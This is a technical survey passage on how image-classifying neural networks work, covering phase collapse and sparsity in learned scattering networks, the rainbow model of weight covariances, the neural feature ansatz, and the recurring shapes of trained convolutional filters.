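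The additions need no extra layer, because the next convolution can sum the four outputs with equal weights. Some evidence suggests that trained networks have suitable filters. Guth and colleagues reproduce a figure by Shang and colleagues (2016) in which the first-layer filters of AlexNet form pairs, with roughly the same stripes at two different phases. The figure covers only the first layer and does not show that later layers add the paired outputs this way.

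A ReLU can also act as a threshold. For an input $u$ and a threshold $b\ge0$,

$$\rho(u-b)=\tfrac12\max(|u|-b,0)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(u)\max(|u|-b,0).$$

For $b \ge 0$, the ReLU $\max(u-b, 0)$ is the sum of two terms. The first discards the sign of $u$, as a modulus does. The second is half of a soft-thresholding, which keeps the sign and shrinks the size. With $b=1$, an input of 3 gives 1 + 1 = 2, and −3 gives 1 − 1 = 0. The accuracy of a ReLU network therefore does not show whether it depends on removing signs or on shrinking small values.

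### The case for sparsity

The same three researchers had given thresholding a larger role a year earlier, in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*. They measured how well a representation separates classes by the Fisher ratio,

$$\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big\|\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\mu_c\big\|^2,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$ relative to the overall mean, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\Sigma_W$ describes the average spread within a class. Two classes with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 have a ratio of 1. Halving the standard deviation raises the ratio to 4. A network can therefore improve the ratio by moving the class means apart or by shrinking the spread around them.

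A ReLU can move the means of two classes apart. If both classes have Gaussian features with mean 0, but standard deviations of 1 and 3, their means after the ReLU are about 0.4 and 1.2.

Soft-thresholding reduces the spread within a class when only a few coefficients carry information about the class. Suppose an image has 1,000 coefficients, of which ten equal 10 and the rest equal 0. Variation within the class adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coefficient, so the total variance is 1,000. Soft-thresholding at 1.5 lowers this to about 55, while the ten large coefficients only shrink from 10 to 8.5. The paper proves a general bound of this kind for classes made of many Gaussian clusters with sparse centres, and on its account a deep network removes such noise repeatedly.

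*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* compared soft-thresholding with an absolute value in small networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, soft-thresholding worked almost as well, with an error of 1.4% compared with 1.3% for the absolute value. On CIFAR-10, where the class means nearly coincide, it did worse, with an error of 34.8% compared with 28.1%.

The deep version alternates fixed wavelets and rectifiers with learned thresholding steps. Each step multiplies the channels by a learned matrix $F$, soft-thresholds the result and multiplies by the transpose $F^T$. Training keeps $F^TF$ close to the identity, so the step would leave its input almost unchanged without the threshold. Adding these steps to a network with learned mixing lowered the error from 12.8% to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.3% to 31.4% on ImageNet. A ReLU with a threshold did slightly better, at 7.6% and 29.7%.

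Thresholding helped considerably in a network that already removed phases, but the 2022 network reached almost the same accuracy without thresholding.

### Replacing the modulus

Guth and colleagues then kept the thresholding but left out the phase collapse. They replaced the modulus with functions of the form $\rho(|z|)\,e^{i\varphi}$, which change the size of a coefficient $z$ but keep its phase $\varphi$. One was soft-thresholding, with a threshold learned separately for each channel. The others were a hyperbolic tangent, a sigmoid with learned parameters, and the soft-sign $|z|/(1+|z|)$, all of which compress large values.

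A similar test used a ResNet-18 without biases, which learns its own spatial filters. In this network, the phase of a value is its sign, so the absolute value corresponds to the modulus. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Nonlinearity | Wavelet network, CIFAR-10 | With skip, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 without biases, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus or absolute value | 11.7 | 7.7 | 35.3 |
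| Soft-thresholding | 36.7 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 40.7 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| Sigmoid | 38.5 | 17.0 | not reported |
| Soft-sign | 39.9 | 19.5 | 49.3 |
| ReLU | not tested | not tested | 32.6 |

Without the skip connection, every phase-preserving network does worse than fixed scattering, whose error is 27.7%, even though these networks have learned mixing and fixed scattering does not. The ImageNet results make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to fixed wavelets. (The sigmoid has no ImageNet result because its training was unstable.)

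The absolute value does not fully replace a ReLU, since using it raises the error by 2.7 points. A ReLU without a bias equals $\tfrac12|u|+\tfrac12u$, where the first term removes the sign of the input and the second keeps it. The skip connection provides the modulus and the unchanged input as separate channels, and it also improves on the modulus alone. In both cases, the best network combines a part that removes phases with a part that retains some phase information.

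Guth and colleagues also explain why repeated thresholding would bring little benefit. They prove that the sparser the coefficients are, the more random their phases must be. Coefficients with independent, uniformly random phases cannot become much sparser after another change of basis. They estimate numerically that the sum of the moduli can fall by at most about 11%, so a second threshold could remove little more clutter. Collapsing the phases between two thresholding steps removes this obstacle.

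The same argument explains the earlier success of networks that compute sparse codes. The dictionary network tested on ImageNet, for example, used ReLUs to compute a non-negative code and started from scattering coefficients, which have already lost their phases. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that sparsity works without phase collapse.

### What "necessary" means in one architecture

Guth and colleagues call phase collapses "both necessary and sufficient" to separate image classes linearly. Their evidence for sufficiency is a network that separates the classes using phase collapses, although the version that matches ResNet-18 also passes phases along its skip connection. Necessity is harder to establish because it is a claim about every network without phase collapse. The experiments tested four phase-preserving functions in the wavelet network and three in ResNet-18. They support the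 narrower claim that replacing phase collapse with any of these functions greatly reduces accuracy in these designs.

The theoretical argument has a similar limit. If a class looks the same after any small shift, a phase-preserving function of a single wavelet coefficient has mean 0, so it can't separate class means. This may not hold once a network mixes frequencies. Suppose one wavelet coefficient is $a=e^{i\theta}$ and another, at twice the frequency, is $b=e^{2i\theta}$, where the angle $\theta$ depends on the pattern's position. Both have mean 0 over all positions. Applying the phase-preserving function $z\mapsto z|z|^2$ to their sum produces the term $a^2\bar b$, whose phase is $2\theta-2\theta=0$ at every position. The other terms average to 0, so the result has mean 1. For a class with $b=-e^{2i\theta}$, the mean is −1.

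A phase-preserving network can thus separate some shift-invariant classes in principle. This may be one reason why the networks in the table do far better than chance, which would give a 90% error rate on CIFAR-10. Another is that real photographs are not fully shift-invariant. In the networks Guth and colleagues trained, phase-preserving nonlinearities worked much less well than a modulus, but their results do not show that this holds for every design.

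A network can also remove phase by multiplying a coefficient by its complex conjugate, which gives $z\bar z=|z|^2$. The replacement experiments changed only functions of a single coefficient, so they provide no evidence about architectures that multiply channels together.

### Swapping phases inside trained networks

In 1981 Oppenheim and Lim combined the Fourier moduli of one photograph with the Fourier phases of another. The result looked like the photograph that supplied the phases. Yıldırım carried out the same exchange on the hidden activations of trained classifiers. For two images A and B of different classes, the intervention replaces the activation $h_A$ at a chosen layer with

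$$\tilde h_A=|h_A|\,\frac{h_B}{|h_B|},$$

which has the sizes of A's values and the phases of B's. The rest of the network then runs as usual. For a real number the fraction is its sign, so $|3|$ with the sign of −2 becomes −3.

The study used 2,488 pairs of images from 100 ImageNet classes and four networks:

- PRISM2D, which uses complex numbers internally
- GFNet, which filters its feature maps in the Fourier domain
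- ViT-B/16, a vision transformer
- ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18

By the last block, the prediction matched the phase donor's class in 76% of cases for PRISM2D, 75% for GFNet, 91% for ViT and 88% for ResNet-50. The networks' accuracies on unmodified images are about 78%, 78%, 93% and 93%, so they predicted the donor's class nearly as often as they would have from its complete activations. The same swap on raw pixels changed the prediction to the donor's class only about 14% of the time in PRISM2D and GFNet.

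Yıldırım also removed magnitude and phase information separately. In PRISM2D and GFNet, replacing every image's magnitudes with their average over a batch left accuracy near 78%, but randomising the phases reduced it to about 2%. When a third image C supplied the phases instead of B, the predictions switched to C.

Even without any learned structure, the swap produces a vector closer in direction to the phase donor. For example, if $h_A=(3,1,-2,1)$ and $h_B=(2,-1,1,3)$, combining A's sizes with B's signs gives $(3,-1,2,1)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with B and 0.33 with A. For long vectors of independent Gaussian noise, the same swap gives a similarity of about 0.64 with the sign donor and 0 with the other vector. In the trained networks, the similarity to the sign donor was 0.7 to 0.8. A linear classifier compares directions, so it tends to predict the class of the image that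 supplied the signs.

Yıldırım acknowledges that these similarities are high by construction and relies instead on the predictions, including those from the test with a third image. That test shows that the predictions depend on the donor, but C gains the same geometric advantage that B had. The results therefore show that signs and phases determine much of what the later layers use, but not that training created a special code for them.

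### Do the findings conflict?

The phase-swapping results are consistent with phase collapse, because the modulus removes signs that depend on exact position, and the sign of a hidden activation usually does not. The output of a striped filter, for example, changes sign when the image moves by half the period of the stripes. But if a trained channel is positive on fur and negative on metal, its sign contains information about the class and stays the same almost everywhere when the image shifts slightly.

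In ResNet-50, the ReLU turns a value's sign into a channel that is on or off, so the useful sign information is kept as magnitude. Swapping signs just before the ReLU changed the prediction in up to 88% of cases in the late blocks, while swapping them afterward had no effect because no values are negative there. Consistent with this, replacing the magnitudes after the ReLU with batch averages reduced accuracy to near chance.

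The phase of a whole feature map, which Yıldırım computed with a Fourier transform across positions, is a closer counterpart of wavelet phase. Replacing this phase in ResNet-50 with that of a donor image changed the prediction to the donor's class in about 70% of cases near the second block, and the effect faded with depth. In the last few blocks, the class information moved into the average of each channel over all positions. Repeated phase collapse would produce this, but it is weak evidence for that mechanism because ResNet-50 averages over positions before its classifier, so the class information has to end up in those averages anyway.

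Phase collapse also allows phases to matter to the class. Two coefficients of the same frequency might be 1 and 1 in one image, and 1 and −1 in another. All four moduli are 1, but if the network adds the coefficients before taking the modulus, the result is 2 for the first image and 0 for the second. A small shift turns both coefficients by the same angle, so these results don't change. The modulus therefore removes the common phase, which depends on position, but the output still depends on the phase difference. Swapping or randomising all phases changes both the common phase and the phase differences, so a large effect on predictions does not show that the network uses the common phase.

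PRISM2D is harder to reconcile with the claim that phase collapse is necessary. Its activation function, soft-thresholding with a learned threshold, preserves phase, and the network keeps complex values until just before the classifier. It is still as accurate as GFNet, which has about the same number of weights and the same training procedure. However, each layer also multiplies two learned linear combinations of the real and imaginary parts of its channels. If one combination is $y$ and the other its conjugate $\bar y$, the product is $|y|^2$, so the network can remove phases without a modulus. Yıldırım does not report whether the trained network does this. PRISM2D therefore shows that a good classifier does not need a modulus or ReLU on its main path, but not whether it needs phase collapse.

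## What do the learned channel weights contain?

Apart from its final classifier, a learned scattering network learns only its channel-mixing matrices, which can hold tens of millions of numbers. Guth, Ménard, Rochette and Mallat argue in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* that most of this detail is left over from the random starting weights, and that the useful part is each layer's weight covariance, a much smaller object. When they replaced the trained weights of a CIFAR-10 network with random ones that had the same covariances, accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. The same model of the weights was inadequate on ImageNet at the widths people use in practice.

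### Different neurons, same kernel

Researchers often call an output channel of a mixing step a neuron. Training a network twice from different random starting weights gives two different sets of neurons, and reordering one set does not generally make it match the other. Earlier studies had found that wide networks nevertheless agree closely on their kernel,

$$\hat k(x,x')=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x'),$$

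where $w_i$ holds the weights of the $i$-th of $d$ neurons, $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, and $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs. The kernel is large when both inputs strongly activate the same neurons.

The law of large numbers explains this agreement for a single layer whose neurons are drawn independently from one distribution. As the layer gets wider, the average over its neurons approaches a fixed value, and the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. Two wide layers can therefore have nearly the same average without sharing any neurons.

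A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Networks A and B each have three neurons that square their weighted sums. The weight vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 60° and 120° in A, and at 30°, 90° and 150° in B. The table gives their activations for two inputs.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, ¼, ¼ | ¾, 0, ¾ |
| (0, 1) | 0, ¾, ¾ | ¼, 1, ¼ |

The individual activations differ, but multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding gives 3/8 in both networks. Squaring the entries of any one row and adding gives 9/8. The same agreement holds for every pair of inputs, because both kernels equal

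$$k(x,x')=\tfrac18\,\|x\|^2\|x'\|^2\,(2+\cos 2\vartheta),$$

where $\vartheta$ is the angle between the inputs.

If two sets of vectors have the same lengths and the same dot products, one is a rotation of the other (possibly with a reflection). Here the first activation in B is always $(2a_1+2a_2-a_3)/3$, where $a_1,a_2,a_3$ are the activations in A, and similar formulas give the other two. Suppose the next layer of A has a neuron whose only input is $a_1$. No single neuron in B computes $a_1$, so the matching neuron in B's next layer has to combine all three activations, with weights 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3. For the input (1, 0), the weighted sum is ½ − 0 + ½ = 1, which equals $a_1$.

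Squaring makes the match exact with only three neurons. With a ReLU or a modulus and random weights, the match is approximate and takes many neurons.

### The rainbow model

The rainbow model extends this idea to every layer. Its first assumption is that each layer depends on the earlier layers only through a rotation like the one above. The second is that, once the earlier layers are fixed, the neurons of a layer are independent draws from one distribution. In symbols,

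$$W_j=W'_j\,\hat A_{j-1}.$$

The rows of $W'_j$ are assumed to be random draws from a distribution that is the same for every training run. The alignment rotation $\hat A_{j-1}$ minimizes the mean squared distance between the previous layer's activations and those of a fixed reference network. Under these assumptions, all sufficiently wide networks provably compute nearly the same function.

The theorem also bounds how fast the aligned activations converge. If the variance of the activations along their $m$-th principal direction falls off like $m^{-\alpha}$, the squared error in one layer is at most a constant times $d^{-\eta}$, with $\eta=(\alpha-1)/(4\alpha-2)$. For $\alpha=2$ this gives $\eta=1/6$, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many neurons. In trained networks $\alpha$ was close to 1, where the theorem guarantees almost no convergence, so the evidence that real networks converge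 comes from experiments.

A Gaussian distribution makes the model much more specific, because a Gaussian with mean zero has no parameters except its covariance. Each layer then factorises as

$$W_j=G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2},$$

where $G_j$ contains independent normal random numbers and $\hat C_j$ is the weight covariance, which one can estimate from a trained layer as $W_j^{\top}W_j/d_j$. If there are two input directions and the covariance has the entries 9 and 0.01 on its diagonal, its square root multiplies the first direction by 3 and the second by 0.1. The random matrix $G_j$ then mixes the results. Training thus determines which directions a layer keeps, and chance determines how individual neurons combine them.

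### What the trained networks had in common

The researchers trained learned scattering networks with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, varying the width by a factor of 64. After alignment, the distance between the activations and those of a wide reference network shrank in every layer as width increased. It also shrank in most layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but in the ResNet's last few layers the distance was still about as large as the activations at the greatest width tested.

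Comparing weight covariances takes more computation, so this comparison used networks with three hidden layers, which reached 84% accuracy. The covariances of separately trained networks also approached a common limit as the networks got wider. In a layer of width 128, projecting the weights onto about 30 directions did not lower the accuracy. The eigenvalues of the covariance fell exponentially over these directions and then flattened into the spread that a purely random matrix produces. This flat part is left over from the starting weights.

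Larger networks alternate between discarding and adding dimensions. In a ten-hidden-layer scattering network and a ResNet-18, both trained on ImageNet, the scale of the exponential decay grew from about 10 directions in early layers to about 60 in late ones. After each nonlinearity, the activations again spread over many directions.

PCA on a layer's input activations can sometimes find the important directions without using labels. In layer 2 of the seven-hidden-layer network, the PCA directions captured the learned covariance almost as well as its own eigenvectors did, and projecting the weights onto them preserved accuracy similarly well. PCA predicted the important directions less well in layers 4 and 6. A plausible explanation is that early layers mostly keep whatever varies across images, while deeper layers increasingly select what distinguishes the categories.

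### Drawing new weights

In the most demanding test, the researchers built a new network layer by layer from the covariances of one trained network. They drew random weights for the first layer, found the rotation that best aligned its activations with those of the trained network, and applied that rotation to the second layer's covariance before drawing its weights. They continued this way through all seven layers.

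At the largest width, the new network reached 85% accuracy with the original network's final classifier, rotated to fit, and 89% with a retrained classifier, compared with 92% for the original network. The new network contained none of the original neurons, so most of the original network's accuracy did not depend on those specific neurons.

The result is weaker evidence that a good classifier needs learned covariances. Most fixed layered kernels of this kind score below 83% on CIFAR-10, but the infinitely wide untrained network of Shankar and colleagues reached 90%. That network uses a different architecture and preprocessing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the covariances.

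### How training changes the weights

The researchers also tracked the weights during training, measuring each neuron along the principal directions of the final covariance. Training mainly stretched the whole population of neurons along a few of these directions, starting with the most important, and hardly changed the neurons' positions relative to each other.

For example, two neurons might start with components (0.5, −1.2) and (−0.8, 0.3) along two such directions. If training stretches the first direction fivefold and leaves the second alone, they end at (2.5, −1.2) and (−4, 0.3). Dividing each neuron's first component by 5 recovers the starting weights. Undoing the stretch in the trained networks also approximately recovered their random initialisation.

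This helps explain why the Gaussian model works here, since stretching a Gaussian cloud of points gives another Gaussian cloud. It also means a neuron's final role depends largely on its random starting position. According to the paper, training might not preserve a strongly non-Gaussian initialisation in the same way.

### Where the Gaussian model fails

Even on CIFAR-10, the trained weights are not exactly Gaussian. If they were, removing the estimated covariance should leave a matrix of independent normal numbers, whose eigenvalues fall within a known range. Instead, 2% of the eigenvalues fell outside that range in layer 2, 4% in layer 4 and 8% in layer 6. Removing the covariance had reduced the share in layer 6 from more than 25%, but the fit still worsened with depth. Passing this test would not prove that the weights are Gaussian, because many other random matrices have the same range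 of eigenvalues. Narrower networks also lost more accuracy when the researchers resampled their weights.

When they repeated the analysis with scattering networks trained on ImageNet, the Gaussian approximation was inadequate at practical widths. They suggest that more complex tasks may require wider networks. The weights may also form several clusters with different roles, which would have to be described by a mixture of Gaussians rather than a single one.

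The model also depends on the fixed wavelets. Ordinary convolutional networks learn spatial filters that each respond to a particular frequency and orientation, and a single Gaussian can't produce such a population. Suppose half of a layer's filters detect horizontal stripes and half detect vertical stripes. A Gaussian with the same covariance weights both patterns equally, but it is just as likely to produce any mixture of them as either pure pattern, so only about 22% of its draws would lie within 10° of a pure pattern. Fixing the wavelets in advance avoids this problem because only the channel weights are left to model.

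These failures don't rule out the more general rainbow model, which allows any weight distribution, but that model is harder to test. The researchers checked that covariances rotate as predicted, but did not check finer features of the weight distribution. It is also an open question whether neurons stay independent. The researchers cite theoretical work on one-hidden-layer networks which suggests that very long training makes them dependent.

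Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) provide an indirect test in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, using ordinary fully connected networks without fixed wavelets. They trained many networks on MNIST and asked which random model fits the weight matrices. A model with independent Gaussian weights fitted well at initialisation but poorly after training. A Gaussian model with 13 parameters, which allows correlations between weights, fitted well throughout. They set its parameters using averages of single weights and of products of two weights, then checked its predictions for products of three and four.

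Widening the layers produced specific departures from Hirst and Ramgoolam's 13-parameter model, whereas resampled scattering networks improved with width. The two findings are not directly comparable because Hirst and Ramgoolam did not align their networks by rotation. Relabeling the neurons does not change the model's parameters, so the model can describe typical correlations but cannot identify which 30 directions a particular layer has learned.

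### Which directions does training select?

The rainbow model takes the covariances from a trained network and does not predict them. A separate line of work tries to, using gradients. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that a layer gives most weight to the directions that most affect the network's output. They measure this effect with the average gradient outer product,

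$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top},$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for training example $i$ and $f$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the output. If a small change in one input feature affects the output three times as much as the same change in another, its diagonal entry in $M$ is nine times as large. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes these diagonal entries as a measure of each feature's importance.

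The neural feature ansatz is the proposal that $W^{\top}W$ is proportional to $M$, or in later versions to a power $M^{s}$. Since $W^{\top}W$ is the weight covariance up to a constant factor, the ansatz predicts this covariance, which the rainbow model leaves unspecified.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it on 121 tabular classification tasks, initializing the first layer's weights near zero, and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices. They also trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. Both matrices gave the greatest weight to pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points from 90.8%. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, confirming that the network relied on them.

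The ansatz also fits standard convolutional networks, which the Gaussian rainbow model fits poorly. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compared the covariance of the filters in each layer with gradients for small patches of that layer's input. The correlation was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, both trained on ImageNet. This is consistent with the Gaussian model's failure, because a covariance can be predictable even if the individual weights are far from Gaussian. The paper's proof covers only a single step of gradient descent from zero weights.

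Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, built networks that closely resemble the rainbow factorisation. Each layer multiplies its input by $M^{1/2}$, computed from a simple predictor fitted at that layer, and then applies untrained random neurons. Images of the same class moved closer together from layer to layer. Multiplying by $M^{1/2}$ caused all of this clustering, and the random neurons slightly reversed it. In ordinary networks trained from small initial weights, the part of each weight matrix that $W^{\top}W$ determines also caused most of the clustering.

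### Tests of the gradient rule

According to *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), the similarity is typically high but below 1, and depends on the initialisation, architecture, data and training procedure.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions on training, the ansatz holds for networks of $L$ linear layers with the power $s=1/L$. For example, if three such layers together amplify a signal by 8, each amplifies it by 2. Then $M=8^2=64$ and $W^{\top}W=2^2=4$, the cube root of 64.

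For nonlinear networks they give a counterexample with two ReLU neurons:

$$f(x)=\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0).$$

Each neuron reads one coordinate, so $W^{\top}W$ is the identity matrix. If positive and negative inputs are equally common in both coordinates, the gradient matrix is

$$M=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼, and no positive power makes them equal, so the ansatz fails. Yet the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices, which is the measure used in the experiments on tabular data and ImageNet, is exactly 1. A high correlation is therefore weaker evidence than proportionality, although such an accidental match is much less likely for large matrices.

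Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative from the condition that training has settled. At that point, the gradient of the loss exactly balances weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights at a rate $\lambda$. Multiplying this condition by $W^{\top}$ gives

$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_h\ell_i\,h_i^{\top},$$

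where $\nabla_h\ell_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the layer's input $h_i$. In five-layer networks trained to convergence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the weights better than the gradient outer product did.

They also constructed data on which the two disagree sharply. The target was $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and almost every example was the point (1, 1, 0, 0), where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the output. The gradient outer product therefore concentrated on those two features. But the network needed much larger weights on $x_3$ and $x_4$ to fit the few remaining examples. The gradient outer product had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with $W^{\top}W$, while the new formula had a similarity of 0.994.

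The formula is limited as an explanation of learning because it holds wherever training converges, whether the solution is good or bad, and it correlated poorly with the weights during most of training. The gradient outer product can fail at the end of training, but it gives a more intuitive reason why training would strengthen some directions and weaken others.

### Neurons or subspaces?

Researchers disagree about what to interpret in a trained network. Some look for individual neurons with recognisable meanings, such as one that responds to dog faces. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* instead treats the eigenvectors of the weight covariance as the learned features. The paper concludes that in sufficiently wide networks, the relevant information lies in these covariances and not in individual neurons. Resampling the weights supports this on CIFAR-10, because it changes every neuron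 but preserves most of the accuracy.

The evidence from ImageNet is less favourable to the Gaussian model. Other researchers have found neurons with specific meanings in networks trained on ImageNet, and the model's proponents cite this as further evidence against it. Such neurons could reflect clustering that a covariance cannot capture.

The two-neuron function of Tansley and colleagues shows that the covariance of the weights can leave out information a network needs. The function's slope changes abruptly along the two coordinate axes, so a network with two ReLU neurons can compute it only if each neuron reads one coordinate. Rotating both neurons' weight vectors by 45° leaves the covariance unchanged, but then no choice of output weights lets the network compute the function. With hundreds of neurons in random directions, a network could approximate the function closely. This agrees with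 the finding that resampling works better in wider networks, and suggests that the right unit of explanation may depend on how many neurons a network has for the task.

If a covariance had only one large eigenvalue, every important neuron would respond to the same direction, and interpreting any one of them would amount to interpreting the subspace. With 30 important directions, this no longer holds, because a neuron can combine all 30.

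Replacing neurons with subspaces isn't enough to make the features interpretable. The lipstick network was easy to interpret because the directions were in its first layer, but in deeper layers they are as hard to interpret as the filters. Principal directions also have to be perpendicular, though meaningful concepts need not be.

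## Are the spatial filters of trained networks wavelets?

Many first-layer filters of AlexNet look like wavelets. Deeper spatial filters are mostly simpler: small blobs, edge filters and bright centres with dark surrounds. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes eight typical ones with Gaussian functions and their derivatives. A ConvNeXt V2 network limited to these eight formulas was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own filters. But networks may not need the filters that training produces. In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), Gavrikov and Keuper left the spatial filters of several standard networks at their random starting values, which reduced ImageNet accuracy by only 3 to 8 points.

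### The first layer

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton displayed AlexNet's first-layer filters as small colour pictures in 2012. *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* (Cotter and Kingsbury, 2017) describes roughly half of them as greyscale stripes with one orientation, and the other half as colour blobs without fine detail. The stripes resemble Gabor filters, which are Morlet wavelets without the small correction that makes the weights sum to zero. The colour blobs are not wavelets, and their closest counterpart in a scattering transform is the blur $\phi_J$.

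Shang and colleagues found phase-shifted pairs among the striped filters. How well these pairs can replace complex wavelets depends on the phase difference. If two filters differ by a quarter of a period, their outputs are the real and imaginary parts of a wavelet coefficient, which together give its modulus. If one filter is the negative of the other, rectifying and adding their outputs gives only the absolute value of the real part, which drops to zero when uniform stripes shift by a quarter of a period.

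The spatial filters in a network's first layer are a poor guide to those in later layers. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the eight convolutional layers of VGG-11 and found that only the first layer's spatial filters followed a different pattern from the rest.

### The same patterns in every deeper layer

For each layer, Guth and Ménard took the spatial filters for all pairs of input and output channels and computed the covariance of their weights. For 7×7 filters this is a 49×49 matrix, which records how the weights at each pair of pixels vary together. Its leading eigenvectors are the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters.

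From the second layer on, the same few eigenvectors appeared in every layer, growing only slightly larger with depth. They also appeared with 3×3 and 5×5 filters and in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks trained on random labels had them too, although their channel weights differed greatly from those learned with true labels. Guth and Ménard matched the spatial patterns by eye and gave no numerical measure of fit.

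Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, wrote down a formula for such a covariance. They studied ConvMixer and ConvNeXt, two networks with large depthwise filters (one spatial filter per channel). If $p$ and $q$ are two pixel positions relative to the centre of the filter, their formula is

$$\Sigma(p,q)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(g(p)+g(q)\big)\,g(p-q)-g(p)\,g(q)\Big],\qquad g(p)=e^{-|p|^2/(2\sigma)},$$

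apart from effects at the filter's border. The first term makes nearby weights similar and gives central weights the most variance. The second makes weights on opposite sides of the centre tend to have opposite signs. The width $\sigma$ grows with depth.

Three neighbouring pixels in a row show which patterns follow from this. With $\sigma=1$, the covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.42&0.18&-0.10\\0.18&0.50&0.18\\-0.10&0.18&0.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

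Its eigenvectors are roughly (½, 1, ½), which is a blob, (−1, 0, 1), which is an edge filter, and (−1, 1, −1), which is a centre with an opposite surround. They account for 51%, 39% and 10% of the variance, respectively.

These patterns require little more than smooth filters without a preferred side. For example, a mirror-symmetric covariance always has (−1, 0, 1) as an eigenvector. Training can produce smooth filters because each gradient step adds a weighted sum of input patches to a filter, and neighbouring values in a patch tend to be similar. This would also explain why random labels give the same result. The universality that Guth and Ménard found may therefore come from general properties of images rather than from a particular set of filters that classification requires.

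Trockman and colleagues tested how much of the structure matters by drawing random filters from a Gaussian distribution with this covariance, freezing them, and training the rest of the network for 50 passes through ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Network | Ordinary random filters, frozen | Filters from the formula, frozen | Trained filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 64.2 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
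| ConvMixer-1024/32 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| ConvMixer-512/12 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 51.4 | 64.5 | 70.0 |

The formula recovers 11 of the 12 points that ordinary random filters lose in ConvNeXt-Tiny, and about 13 of 19 in the much smaller ConvNeXt-Atto. Trockman and colleagues chose its width settings in a short search on ImageNet, so the filters are not entirely independent of the task. They found that the formula worked poorly for 3×3 filters on CIFAR-10, and they believe these filters have a fundamentally different structure.

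Guth and Ménard also froze spatial filters, using their five leading eigenvectors and the negatives of these. They applied all ten filters to every channel, followed by a ReLU and learned channel mixing, and recovered most of the original accuracy. Because each filter is paired with its negative, the network is a real-valued counterpart of the learned scattering network with a skip connection.

### From a million filters to ten types

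A shared covariance doesn't determine what individual filters look like. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) sorted individual filters. They saw no structure in single filters beyond the first layer of ordinary networks such as VGG and ResNet, but clear shapes at every depth of depthwise networks. They therefore collected more than a million 5×5 and more than a million 7×7 depthwise filters from many trained models.

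They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each filter with one number between 0 and 1. Moving that number from 0 to 1 produced a continuous range of shapes, which they divided by hand into ten main types for 7×7 filters:

- a bright centre with a dark surround, and its negative
- a first derivative in the horizontal direction, and its negative
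- a first derivative in the vertical direction, and its negative
- a second derivative, and its negative
- a cross, and its negative

A 7×7 filter counted as classified if its cosine similarity with some reconstructed shape was at least 0.7, ignoring the filter's average weight. By this measure, the ten types covered 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 95% in ConvNeXt Tiny, 81% in HorNet Tiny and 57% in the ConvMixer tested. The threshold is lenient, because a similarity of 0.7 means the shape accounts for only about half of the filter's energy. But chance can't explain the matches, since two unrelated random filters of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.14.

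The crosses fit wavelet theory least well. Their weights have large sums, whereas a wavelet's weights sum to zero. They become more common with depth and dominate the last layer of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, but they are rare in EfficientNet. Babaiee and colleagues know of no exact formula for them. The closest they found adds a vertical and a horizontal ridge, $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2}$, but the trained crosses have a stronger centre.

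The clusters also seem to matter less for accuracy than their regularity suggests. ConvNeXt-Tiny worked almost as well with Trockman and colleagues' random filters, which vary continuously around a mean of zero and form no clusters.

### The master key filters hypothesis

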